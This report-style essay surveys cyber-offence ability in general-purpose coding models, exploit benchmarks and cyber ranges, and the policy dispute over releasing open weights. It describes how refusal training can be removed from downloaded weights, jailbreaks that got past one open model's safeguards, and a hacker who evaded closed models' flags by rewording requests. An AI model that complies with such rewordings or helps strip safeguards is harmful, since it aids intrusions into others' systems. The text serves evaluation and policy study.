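# Cyber-offence capability in general-purpose coding models and the cost of removing their safeguards

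## Coding models, refusals and downloadable weights

A coding model is a large language model that reads, writes and changes software. Most of the strong ones are general-purpose, so the same model can draft a letter or work through a large program, run it, read the error messages and correct it. These models can also find mistakes in software, including some that let an outsider take control of a computer. Developers therefore train their models to refuse to help with attacks. Some developers also publish their models for download, and anyone who downloads one can train it further, including in ways that undo the refusals. Whether publishing these models is wise depends largely on how they acquire their skills, how they lose their safeguards, and how well anyone can measure their abilities.

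A model is a neural network, a web of simple connected units, and its *weights* are the learned numbers that set the strength of each connection. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights as a file that anyone may download, run and modify. Users can reach a *closed model* only through a service that its developer controls. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most of their developers don't release the training data or the training code.

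### How a coding model is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet and including a lot of source code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, states that this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, has broad knowledge and some programming skill but does not reliably follow instructions.

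Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between the two, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training, on more specialised data with some general data mixed in. Mid-training is meant to strengthen chosen abilities, such as coding and mathematics, without losing general ones, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

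Developers seldom say what goes into this stage. One exception is *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, October 2026), which gives the recipe used by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA. About two fifths of the data came from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program together with the surrounding code and discussion. A fifth was whole repositories (all the files of a software project), chosen so that the files depend on one another. Another fifth was repeated from earlier pretraining data, to keep the model from forgetting. A tenth was agentic traces, which are records of models working through tasks with tools, testing changes and recovering from failures. The rest was edit histories, build logs and long documents. The model could take in 256,000 tokens (fragments of words or code) at once, up from 8,000 in pretraining, so that it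 could read a whole project rather than only single files.

Singhal and colleagues measured the effect of mid-training by giving identical further training to versions of a model with and without it. The version with 500 billion tokens of mid-training solved 64.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software repairs, compared with 60.7% for the version without. On a version of the test covering several programming languages, mid-training raised the score from 55.8% to 62.8%. These are moderate gains on an already capable model, and in a smaller experiment most of the improvement came from the agentic traces. The recipe lists no source devoted to attacking computers. It consists of ordinary records of software engineering, from which a model learns to follow data through a large program and interpret error logs, skills that security researchers use for much of their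 working day.

Post-training comes last. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. For code, the reward can be automated by testing the program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs. Distillation, another form of post-training, trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

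Developers also add refusals during post-training. They reward the model for declining harmful requests, then look for *jailbreaks* (prompts that get round the refusals) and train the model against those as well. The model gains skill at every stage of training. Refusal training teaches it when to withhold help, but what it learned earlier about memory, networks or cryptography largely stays in the weights. To limit the knowledge itself, developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data or apply "unlearning", further training meant to suppress a particular ability. The report finds filtering more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours, and describes current unlearning methods as fragile.

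### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

A closed model usually has several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the company's preparations for releasing a model with strong cyberattack skills, lists trained refusals, classifiers that check for misuse during use, and later detection and disruption of abusive activity. OpenAI also limited the most advanced security functions to selected users. Only the trained refusals are in the weights. The other measures rely on the company's software and staff, and they work because every request passes through its computers.

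Publishing a model's weights removes the developer's control over access. A person who runs the model on a private machine sends nothing to the developer, so there is no traffic to filter and no account to close. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that monitoring, classifiers and user bans depend on control over access, so nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can add its own filters, but users can avoid them by running the model elsewhere.

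A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but AISI describes that training as often easily reversible by anyone with the weights. The effects of data filtering also remain, and they are harder to undo because the user must supply what the model never learned.

A developer also cannot take back a model once its weights are released. Hosting sites can delete it, which puts off casual users, but existing copies remain and anyone can pass them on. Many users value this permanence because they can build on a model that no provider can alter or withdraw, and they can also keep their data on their own machines. The operator of a closed service can fix a weakness for all users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accordingly lists worst-case testing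 among its priorities for open-weight models. In such a test, the developer modifies the model as a capable adversary might, including by retraining it for harm, and measures the result before release.

The division between open and closed models is not sharp. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it further on their own examples) while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Closed weights can also leak. A thief would have the same control over a stolen model as a downloader has over a published one, and the stolen model would probably be more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed public case of such a theft was known up to December 2025.

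### Flaws, exploits and attacks

Programmers write source code, which people can read. For many languages, a tool called a compiler then turns it into a *binary*, the machine instructions that the processor carries out. A binary usually lacks most of the names and comments that explain a program, and reverse engineering means working out from the binary what the program does. A running program keeps its data in memory, which is like a long row of numbered cells. Some cells hold ordinary data such as text or pictures, and others hold addresses that tell the processor which instructions to carry out next.

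In C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, the programmer has to make sure that each piece of data stays within the memory allotted to it. A mistake can let outside data overwrite memory that controls what the program does. The operating system is a particularly valuable target because it divides the machine's resources among programs and controls what each can access, so a flaw in it can give a restricted account full control. Modern systems defend against such mistakes by placing code and data at random positions in memory, so that an intruder cannot know the addresses in advance, and by confining risky programs to a *sandbox*, a walled-off area with few permissions. Code that works this close to the machine is called "low-level".

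A *flaw*, or vulnerability, is a mistake that affects security. An *exploit* is a working demonstration that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. There can be many steps between the two, which *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes as a ladder. At the bottom, an input only reaches the faulty code. Next, it makes the program misbehave or crash. Higher up, the exploit writer gains controlled access to memory inside the sandbox, then outside it, and at the top can run any code on the target. Many flaws never lead to more than a crash.

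Security researchers also classify flaws by who knows about them. A *zero-day* is a flaw the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no repair exists. An *n-day* is a flaw with a published repair, but anyone who has not installed it is still exposed.

A full attack needs more than an exploit. A widely used model from the defence company Lockheed Martin divides an intrusion into seven stages. The intruder studies the target, prepares a tool, delivers it, exploits a flaw, installs a lasting foothold, controls it remotely, and achieves the goal, such as stealing files. Some attacks need no software flaw, because an employee gives away a password. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) adopts the seven stages for testing AI models.

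### Three kinds of test

A *narrow cyber task* is a self-contained problem, often in the style of a "capture the flag" contest, where solving it reveals a secret string. AISI compares models on 70 such tasks in areas that include web attacks, reverse engineering and cryptography. It grades the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 suit a technical person without security training, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Automatic scoring and a fixed set of tasks make it easy to compare models, though the expert-level comparison uses only eight tasks.

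Success on these tests shows that a model has a skill in isolation, but not that it can choose the right skill at the right moment inside an unfamiliar network. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found in 2025 that tests of this period concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected evasion, concealment and keeping a foothold, all of which matter to a real intruder. They wrote 50 new challenges partly to avoid *contamination*, which occurs when a model's training data includes a test's problems or solutions.

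*Exploit-development benchmarks* measure how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working exploit. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws, none reported before 2024, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers. For each flaw, the model gets a short description, the source code and the fix, and has up to 300 turns to reach the most advanced stage of exploitation it can. Lee and Brumley left the engine's normal defences on. Their grading programs run what the model submits, so it cannot pass just by claiming success, and the tests depend on the stage. For the lowest stages, the programs record whether the faulty code ran and compare the faulty version of the engine with the repaired one. For control of memory, they set randomised challenges that change on every run, and for code execution they require a separate proof.

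The model is given the flaw and its fix, so a high score is little evidence that it can find unknown flaws, and 41 flaws in one engine are a narrow basis for conclusions about other software. Many older benchmarks, including CyberGym (1,507 flaws in 188 projects), counted a crash as success. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, which is how the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32% without producing any exploit that ran arbitrary code, in a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Contamination is also a concern. After its Astra model got a perfect score on the public benchmark, OpenAI built a second set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws.

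In a *cyber range*, the model attempts a whole attack on a simulated network. The range that appears most often in published results is AISI's "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Testers report how many steps a model completes on average and how often it finishes the attack. A range can therefore show whether a model can follow a plan through a long operation, which the other two kinds of test barely measure. Models do seem to differ in this ability. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, attributes the remaining lead of the best closed models more to reliability and efficiency over many steps than to basic security knowledge.

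Ranges are easier than well-defended networks in several ways. AISI's have no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. "The Last Ones" was built with a path to the goal, and the model starts with access to the network. The joint British and American assessment therefore concludes only that a model that finishes the range can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, once someone has directed it to do so and given it access. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that stalls at step 11 may lack the security skill for step 12 or may have lost track of the task, and the step count does not distinguish the two. AISI also has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks and treats comparisons based on ranges as weaker evidence.

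The opposite objection is that ranges demand too much. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* (2026) argues that success rates on complete attacks hide progress on the few steps, such as exploit development, where expertise has always been scarce. A person can direct the operation and hand only those steps to the model. If the model does them cheaply, attacks cost less even though no model completes one alone. This is a persuasive reason to read range results together with the narrower tests. However, none of the three kinds of test measures how much a person gains from a model's help. Measuring that requires an *uplift study*, which compares people working with and without the model.

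### Why a low score may understate ability

*Elicitation* is the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do. It includes the tools they provide, the software that connects model and tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computation, all of which can change a result. In the study by Lee and Brumley, one closed model reached full code execution on a single flaw, but only in its developer's own command-line software. Under the researchers' standard setup, it stopped just short.

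Computation has had the closest study. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, most of them at AISI, looked at how success grows as a model spends more tokens. Their security data covered ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and five models on "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million. They calculated the slope of each curve at the largest budget as

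slope = [score(full budget) − score(half budget)] / log₁₀ 2,

which gives percentage points gained per tenfold increase in tokens, and they counted a curve as still rising if the slope was at least 1. By that measure all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks when the budget ran out, as were three of the five on the range. Of the two that had levelled off, the older and weaker one had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while the newest was already completing most of the steps.

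This threshold is low. A slope of 1 means that the last doubling of the budget raised the score by 0.3 percentage points, and with five attempts at each of 71 tasks, two more successes out of 355 would exceed that. The finding shows that the tests had not reached the models' limits, but not that those limits are far above the scores. McFadyen and colleagues add that newer models reach higher scores at large budgets, so a small fixed budget may understate the newest models most. Comparisons between models can be more robust than the scores themselves. When AISI raised its limit on narrow tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed model as before.

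Refusals can lower a score too, since a model that declines a task fails it. Testers with the developer's cooperation can switch off the external safeguards, as UK AISI / CAISI did for the American closed models in their comparison. Customers do not get those versions, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could obtain from them. By contrast, AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models and thinks its results slightly understate their maximum capability. Someone who has downloaded the weights can go on improving a model for years. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

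### Where developers draw the line

The large developers have set capability levels at which they commit to stronger precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. High models need strong safeguards before release, and Critical ones need them during development as well.

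OpenAI uses automated tests mainly to rule out that a model has reached either level, and relies on expert trials and overall judgement to decide that it has. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, a closed model and, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its first at the Critical level.

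## Three views on open release

OpenAI released Astra as a closed model. The industry has no agreed rule on how capable an open-weight model may be. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to publish an advanced model.

Open release became a public dispute in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was weighing action against such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia organised an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, and dozens of companies signed it. OpenAI and Google joined a few days late, after their absence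 had drawn attention, according to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not sign.

Signing that letter doesn't reliably show what a company thinks about hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. The positions are clearer when grouped by what their supporters think a developer should do with a finished model that is good at attacking computers: keep the weights private, publish them, or publish them only if the model meets some condition.

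### Withhold the weights above a set level

The proposal sets a ceiling on models' cyber ability. Developers may openly release models below it but may offer those above it only as a service.

Anthropic comes closest to this position among the large developers. It has never released an open-weight model, and in April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model for hacking, only to selected defenders. But Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in a July post that the company does not advocate banning open-weight models as a category and wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. According to Axios, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

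In practice, though, a test that a model can fail limits how capable a released model can be, and the limit is stricter for open models. If testers find that a closed model can break into well-defended systems, its developer can still release it with filters and restrictions on who can use it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this and must either weaken the model or withhold the weights. So most of the case for withholding comes from Anthropic's writings, even though the company rejects a general ban.

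*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. The paper also reports strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. Anyone who can run GLM-5.3 can now use it for work that only a few specialists could do before.

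The next step of the argument concerns refusals. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. As Blanco (2026) points out in *GLM-5.3*, the simulation did not run any code, so it measured the model's willingness to help and not whether an attack would succeed. Refusals are meant to control willingness, however, so the result is still relevant to this step.

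The last step is about correcting mistakes. Amodei has argued that developers who release weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Without these ways to correct a mistake, a developer must judge correctly at publication what anyone might later do with the weights. Too much caution is easier to correct, because a developer can later publish weights it withholds today. Waiting forgoes some months of benefit but keeps both choices open, which economists would call option value. This is a stronger argument for delay than for permanent secrecy.

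Anthropic also sought a delay. It expected other models to catch up with Mythos Preview, and in the meantime it let trusted defenders search critical software for flaws under a programme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after the programme began. The value of that short head start depends on how many of the flaws maintainers had fixed by then, and on how many users had installed the fixes.

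One can accept these points about refusals and recall without favouring withholding. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) repeats both warnings but also counts private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research as real benefits. The risk justifies a capability ceiling on open release only if the harm exceeds those benefits above some level and withholding the weights keeps the capability from attackers.

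The first of these additions faces an objection that Anthropic takes seriously, which is that the same skills help people who repair software. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge this about GLM-5.3. Amodei replies that nobody should assume defenders will come out ahead, and he thinks attackers are at least as likely to. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to produce and distribute. He wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. The comparison is weaker for software, because a vendor can write and distribute a fix within days, but it is still relevant because many organisations leave known flaws open for months. Project Glasswing offers a second reply, because it let defenders use the model without giving it to attackers, though this helps only the defenders Anthropic picks.

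Critics also distrust the motive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned of regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules could protect the largest companies by making it harder for rivals to release models. Masnick's headline accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. As Axios observes, closed developers stand to gain from stricter scrutiny of open ones. Their interest doesn't affect whether refusals survive release, which anyone can test, but it is a good reason for someone other than a closed developer to set the ceiling and run the tests. Amodei's request that closed models face them too only partly answers this concern.

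The second addition, that withholding keeps the ability from attackers, is harder to defend, because a ceiling in one country does not stop a company in another from publishing. Amodei's answer is to slow the others down by keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments and stopping industrial-scale distillation of American models. Withholding then depends on the success of this larger policy. The legal side is also uncertain. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights at all. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of their models once they publish them.

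### Release openly

Supporters of open release usually begin their argument with that weakness. Tom Uren, who writes on security policy for the Risky Business newsletter, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), he urges governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as strong as Anthropic's best on a desktop computer, and to focus on tightening the security of public and private systems.

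In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a longer argument. He argues that open models trail closed ones by only a few months, and that attackers can make them more useful than closed models by removing the safety training and adding training of their own. Attackers also have little reason to rely on a service where a dedicated team watches for them. In his view, stopping the spread of open models would require the United States and China to cooperate more closely than they have over Taiwan, Iran or the climate. If Saxe is right on all these points, a restriction would deprive the people who obey it of these models, while attackers would still have models from elsewhere.

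Uren adds that the safeguards on closed models may be less effective than their makers suppose. He cites a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models. Across more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged ten requests in total, and the hacker got what he wanted by rewording them. Uren argues that lawful security testing and crime can look identical in the text of a request, so a model without information about the user's purpose will often misclassify the request. He does not conclude that safeguards are useless. One case cannot show how often safeguards fail this way, but it weakens the contrast between a safe closed model and an unsafe open one.

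Even so, open release would be a poor idea if attackers gained more from it than defenders did. Saxe thinks defenders would gain more, for several reasons. They far outnumber attackers and own far more computing power. They control the software under attack, so they can have a model examine it before they ship it. They are also currently losing, which gives them a strong motive to adopt new tools. A skilled, well-funded attacking team has less to gain, because it can already get into almost any organisation by traditional means.

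These are advantages in principle, and Saxe says that the outcome depends on who adopts the tools, how, and how fast. His list of what lets attackers in gives reason to doubt that defenders will adopt them well. It includes exposed administration pages, accounts without a second login step, and old software with published flaws, all of which organisations have known how to fix for years. A model that finds more flaws helps a company only if the company repairs them. The observation about skilled teams also leaves out unskilled ones, whom a capable model might help more.

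Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access of Mythos, and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Much of the world's software depends on these people, and a scheme that gives access only to chosen partners will leave most of them out. A team that isn't allowed to send its private code to another company can also run an open-weight model itself. The signatories of Nvidia's letter argued more broadly that open weights let customers control their own data and avoid being tied to one supplier, and that competition among many developers lowers costs and spreads the gains from AI.

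Masnick compares open models with Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. He expects a popular open-weight model to become common infrastructure in the same way, and thinks American restrictions would ensure that this model was not American. Saxe makes this a security argument. He asks readers to imagine that most AI in the liberal democracies ran on models indirectly controlled by the Chinese state, and that those models were executing commands on production servers, the machines that run live services. He concedes that stronger American open models would give attackers more capability that nobody could monitor, but he considers dependence on Chinese models much more dangerous. His argument supports open release by American companies specifically. It is not a reason to welcome Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, and it would be much weaker if no Chinese company published strong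 models.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made the most discussed case that the harm itself is bearable. In an essay of 6 October 2026, he considered what would have happened if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more security incidents and thought a leak would have been bad for society, but wrote that the result "looks more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". An acceleration means more of the attacks that already happen, at a faster pace, while a step change would bring a new level of harm, such as the failure of public infrastructure.

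His evidence was GLM-5.3. He wrote that by all measures it had reached the level of ability that made Mythos seem so dangerous, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that there was little public sign that much had changed. People who warned about open weights had in effect made a prediction that events could refute, and he thought they were "set up to be wrong". He also noted in the essay that public reports trace most existing AI-assisted attacks to closed models, not open ones, according to Blanco.

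In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) names some of the warnings he had in mind. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the consequences of such abilities spreading to careless actors "could be severe". Lambert finds the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who predicted chaos from a flood of new exploits, more reasonable. A month without a catastrophe is evidence against Wiblin's claim but only weak evidence against Anthropic's, because Anthropic gave no date and said only what could happen. It is also compatible with much of what Mowshowitz described.

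Lambert also stresses how much has to go right for an attacker. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in the Firefox browser. A criminal with such a page would still have to get victims to open it before Firefox's makers fixed the flaw. Lambert accepts that this is feasible and could be serious, but finding the exploit is only one of several stages, and the others still take time and leave traces.

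The inference from GLM-5.3 to Mythos has a gap. A leak in April would have come before Project Glasswing had done its work. By the time Z.ai published its weights, selected defenders had spent months searching important software with a comparable model, and GLM-5.3 could not exploit any flaws they had already fixed. A quiet September therefore does not show whether the ability is tolerable or the head start was useful, and advocates of withholding would expect it too.

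The lack of evidence is also ambiguous because victims and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, if any. Lambert takes this standing objection seriously. He acknowledged in the October essay that he had much to learn about how the security world works and that a real answer would take years. He returned to the subject later that month, after maintainers disclosed a run of critical flaws in widely used software, which commentators called "Black October".

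In his reply, Lambert still largely stands by what he wrote, though he says he is nervous about it and is not a security expert. He had written that the world would be more or less "fine" after a leak. He is no longer sure that is the right word, because he expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software. He thinks "fine" suits people who, like him, already expected AI to bring difficulties, but understates the turbulence for those who did not. He takes reports of overstretched incident responders as signs of a system that is strained but still working, and he trusts people to muddle through. He thinks open models provide some balance between attack and defence. His whole position depends on the distinction between strained technology companies and failing public infrastructure, which he admits is thin.

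Saxe himself raises the other serious objection, that privacy may matter more to a criminal than a few months of lag behind the closed models. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, his piece about GLM-5.3's predecessor, describes attackers who supervise teams of AI agents through each stage of a break-in, using a model that never refuses on machines where no provider can see them. He expects more of this as open models improve. He still favours spreading the tools and organising the defence better, because he thinks attackers will have the tools either way. Readers who doubt that defenders will organise in time can take the same description as a reason to hold the next model back.

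### Release on conditions

Some developers have looked for a rule that would let them keep publishing models without being the first to give attackers a new capability. Moonshot stated one in October 2026, when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of K3 made by further post-training. It said it did not want open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that the new model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives Moonshot's reasons. The company thinks that such abilities should spread gradually and that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

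The claim can be written as an inequality. Let *c* be the cyber ability of the open model and *F*(*t*) the ability of the strongest closed model that is public at date *t*. Moonshot's claim is then that

*c* < *F*(*t* − 3 months).

A fixed ceiling would require *c* < *T* for some constant *T*, whereas Moonshot's limit rises as closed models improve. If a closed developer makes a large advance in January, the rule allows an open model almost as strong in April, however dangerous that level is. The rule's only safety guarantee is that defenders have had some time with models of equal strength.

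Comparing open models with closed ones also overlooks the fact that closed models reach the public behind filters, monitoring and bans, while open models do not. An open model can be weaker than every leading closed one and still be the strongest model that an attacker can use freely, so the comparison with other open models matters at least as much. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, describes Moonshot's aim as not pushing the limits of freely available models. On Moonshot's own exploit test, K3.1 Pro scored 81%, below the 85.7% that Moonshot measured for a rival open model from DeepSeek. A version trained without the removal of security-related data scored 90.5%, higher than the DeepSeek model.

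Only Moonshot could check any of this at the time, which Maier thought was a serious weakness in an otherwise open argument. An outside check by the AI Security Institute in December found that K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, and that neither model completed the institute's hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November. The result fits the aim of not extending the frontier, but it fits the word "behind" less well, since the open model performed comparably to a closed one that was about five months old. However, Moonshot tested exploit writing, while the ranges cover whole operations, so a model could be behind on one and not on the other.

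OpenAI had used a stricter condition, worst-case testing, a year earlier. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to do harm and tested the result before releasing the model in August 2025. The released model's score would have been the wrong measure of its risk, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further.

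OpenAI then found that the altered model performed worse than o3, a closed model it had already placed below its High level for cybersecurity, and was not substantially more capable than other open-weight models. The comparison with o3 is stronger than Moonshot's because OpenAI had judged o3 on its ability, with or without filters. A model that falls short of o3 is therefore also below the High level, even if it is open. The comparison with other open-weight models estimates marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow.

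Worst-case testing has held up better than the verdict it produced in 2025. A strong open model could pass then because even good closed models were below the High level. A developer near today's frontier who ran the same test might well find the model too capable, and would then have to weaken or withhold it. Worst-case testing may therefore lead a conscientious developer to the same decision as a fixed ceiling on capability.

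*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model's scores on two public benchmarks and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. Z.ai also added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. These systems protect only Z.ai's own service, so anyone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals. Two weeks is long enough to find an unexpected problem, but much too short for the kind of repair programme Anthropic had in mind.

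Under all these conditions, each developer set, ran and marked its own test, a defect that people sympathetic to the conditions have been the first to point out. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call OpenAI's approach sensible on its face but based on a moving target, tied to internal rules and lacking outside oversight. They note that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without a comparable evaluation.

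Suppose that every new open-weight model beats the best existing one by 5% on some measure of attack skill, and that every developer reasonably judges 5% too little to matter. After ten releases, the level has risen by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Any condition that refers only to what is already available permits this increase, including Moonshot's and the second of OpenAI's comparisons. A fixed limit prevents it, but someone has to decide where to set the limit.

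Özcan and colleagues respond by proposing shared, tiered standards. An evaluator would assess a model's ability and decide whether its developer can publish it safely under present conditions, or what further safeguards it would need. More advanced models would face stricter terms, and the weights of some might go only to verified users with approved purposes, much as some medical databases restrict access. *Beyond the Binary* contains a similar scheme, in which openness depends on demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure. Özcan and colleagues also want more investment in tamper-resistant safeguards and in the defences of power grids and other critical services, so that developers can safely release more capable models over time.

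The tiers would remove the decision from the developer and fix the reference point, but they do not yet exist, and Özcan and colleagues accept that agreement will take time. Moonshot's approach is already in use, and it produced numbers that others could later compare with their own. Developers could also adopt common reporting with little effort before they agree on common limits. Maier suggests that all developers, open and closed, could be asked for the comparison Moonshot made.

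### Questions of fact behind the dispute

All sides accept that nobody can recall published weights and that defenders can use what attackers use. They differ in judgement about who should bear the burden of proof and how much to fear dependence on another country's models. Evidence can at least partly settle their other disagreements.

1. Can a developer take attack skill out of a model and leave the coding skill? If so, a ceiling on cyber ability costs ordinary programmers little, and conditions like Moonshot's are cheap to meet. If the two are largely one skill, a ceiling keeps back the best coding models as well.

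2. What does it cost to remove refusals, in money, expertise and lost ability? The case for withholding assumes that almost anyone can do it. If it took the resources of a large laboratory, refusals in a published model would still stop most criminals.

3. How much attack skill can further training add? A large gain would make any measurement of the model as released misleading, Moonshot's included, and would make worst-case testing indispensable. It would also make the tests themselves harder to trust, because an adversary may train the model better than the developer did.

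4. Can anyone build safeguards that last in open weights? Özcan and colleagues think it far too early to rule this out. Success would remove the main reason for treating open and closed models differently.

5. How much do refusals and external safeguards prevent when the developer keeps the weights? Withholding a model protects people only as far as the closed service stops attackers from using it, which Uren's example calls into question.

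6. What does open release add for attackers and for defenders, beyond what they already have? Lambert's acceleration, Saxe's defensive advantage and Anthropic's head start are all claims about this, and they cannot all be right about its size.

7. Could a release rule hold across companies and countries? A ceiling that only American developers respect, or a three-month margin that only Moonshot observes, would change who publishes the strongest open model without changing how strong it is.

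## Can attack skill be separated from coding skill?

To publish a strong coding model that is poor at hacking, a developer has to find something that hacking needs and ordinary programming doesn't. There are few candidates, because attackers and programmers do much the same things with code. The most likely is specialised knowledge, since few programmers need to know how to defeat a browser's defences. Moonshot removed such material from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and measured the effect, so its results are the most direct evidence on the question.

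### What programmers and attackers both do

Programmers spend much of their time reading other people's code and working out what those people assumed, such as that a file exists, that a number is positive or that the user has already logged in. When the program fails, the programmer looks for the assumption that turned out to be false. A security researcher looks for such assumptions before anything has failed, and also asks whether an outsider could make them false on purpose. A model that learns from bug reports and repairs therefore gets a lot of practice at finding faulty assumptions, whether or not anyone labelled the bugs as security problems.

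Working with low-level code also requires reasoning about *state*, which is everything a program tracks at a given moment, such as the values in memory and the steps it has completed. A programmer repairing a crash in C traces a wrong value in memory back to the instruction that wrote it, which may have run much earlier. An exploit writer reasons forward from an input to the state it will produce. Both need to understand accurately how the program uses memory.

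Programmers and attackers also both use debuggers, compilers and test programs, and expect most of their early ideas to be wrong. Reinforcement learning on code rewards a model that forms a guess, runs a test, reads the result and tries again. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, which covers models up to November 2025, describes hacking as the same loop of observing, guessing and testing. Models of that time could write correct commands and interpret logs, but they had trouble keeping the loop going. They drifted from the goal over thousands of actions, lost track of what they had learned about the network, and persisted with approaches that had already failed.

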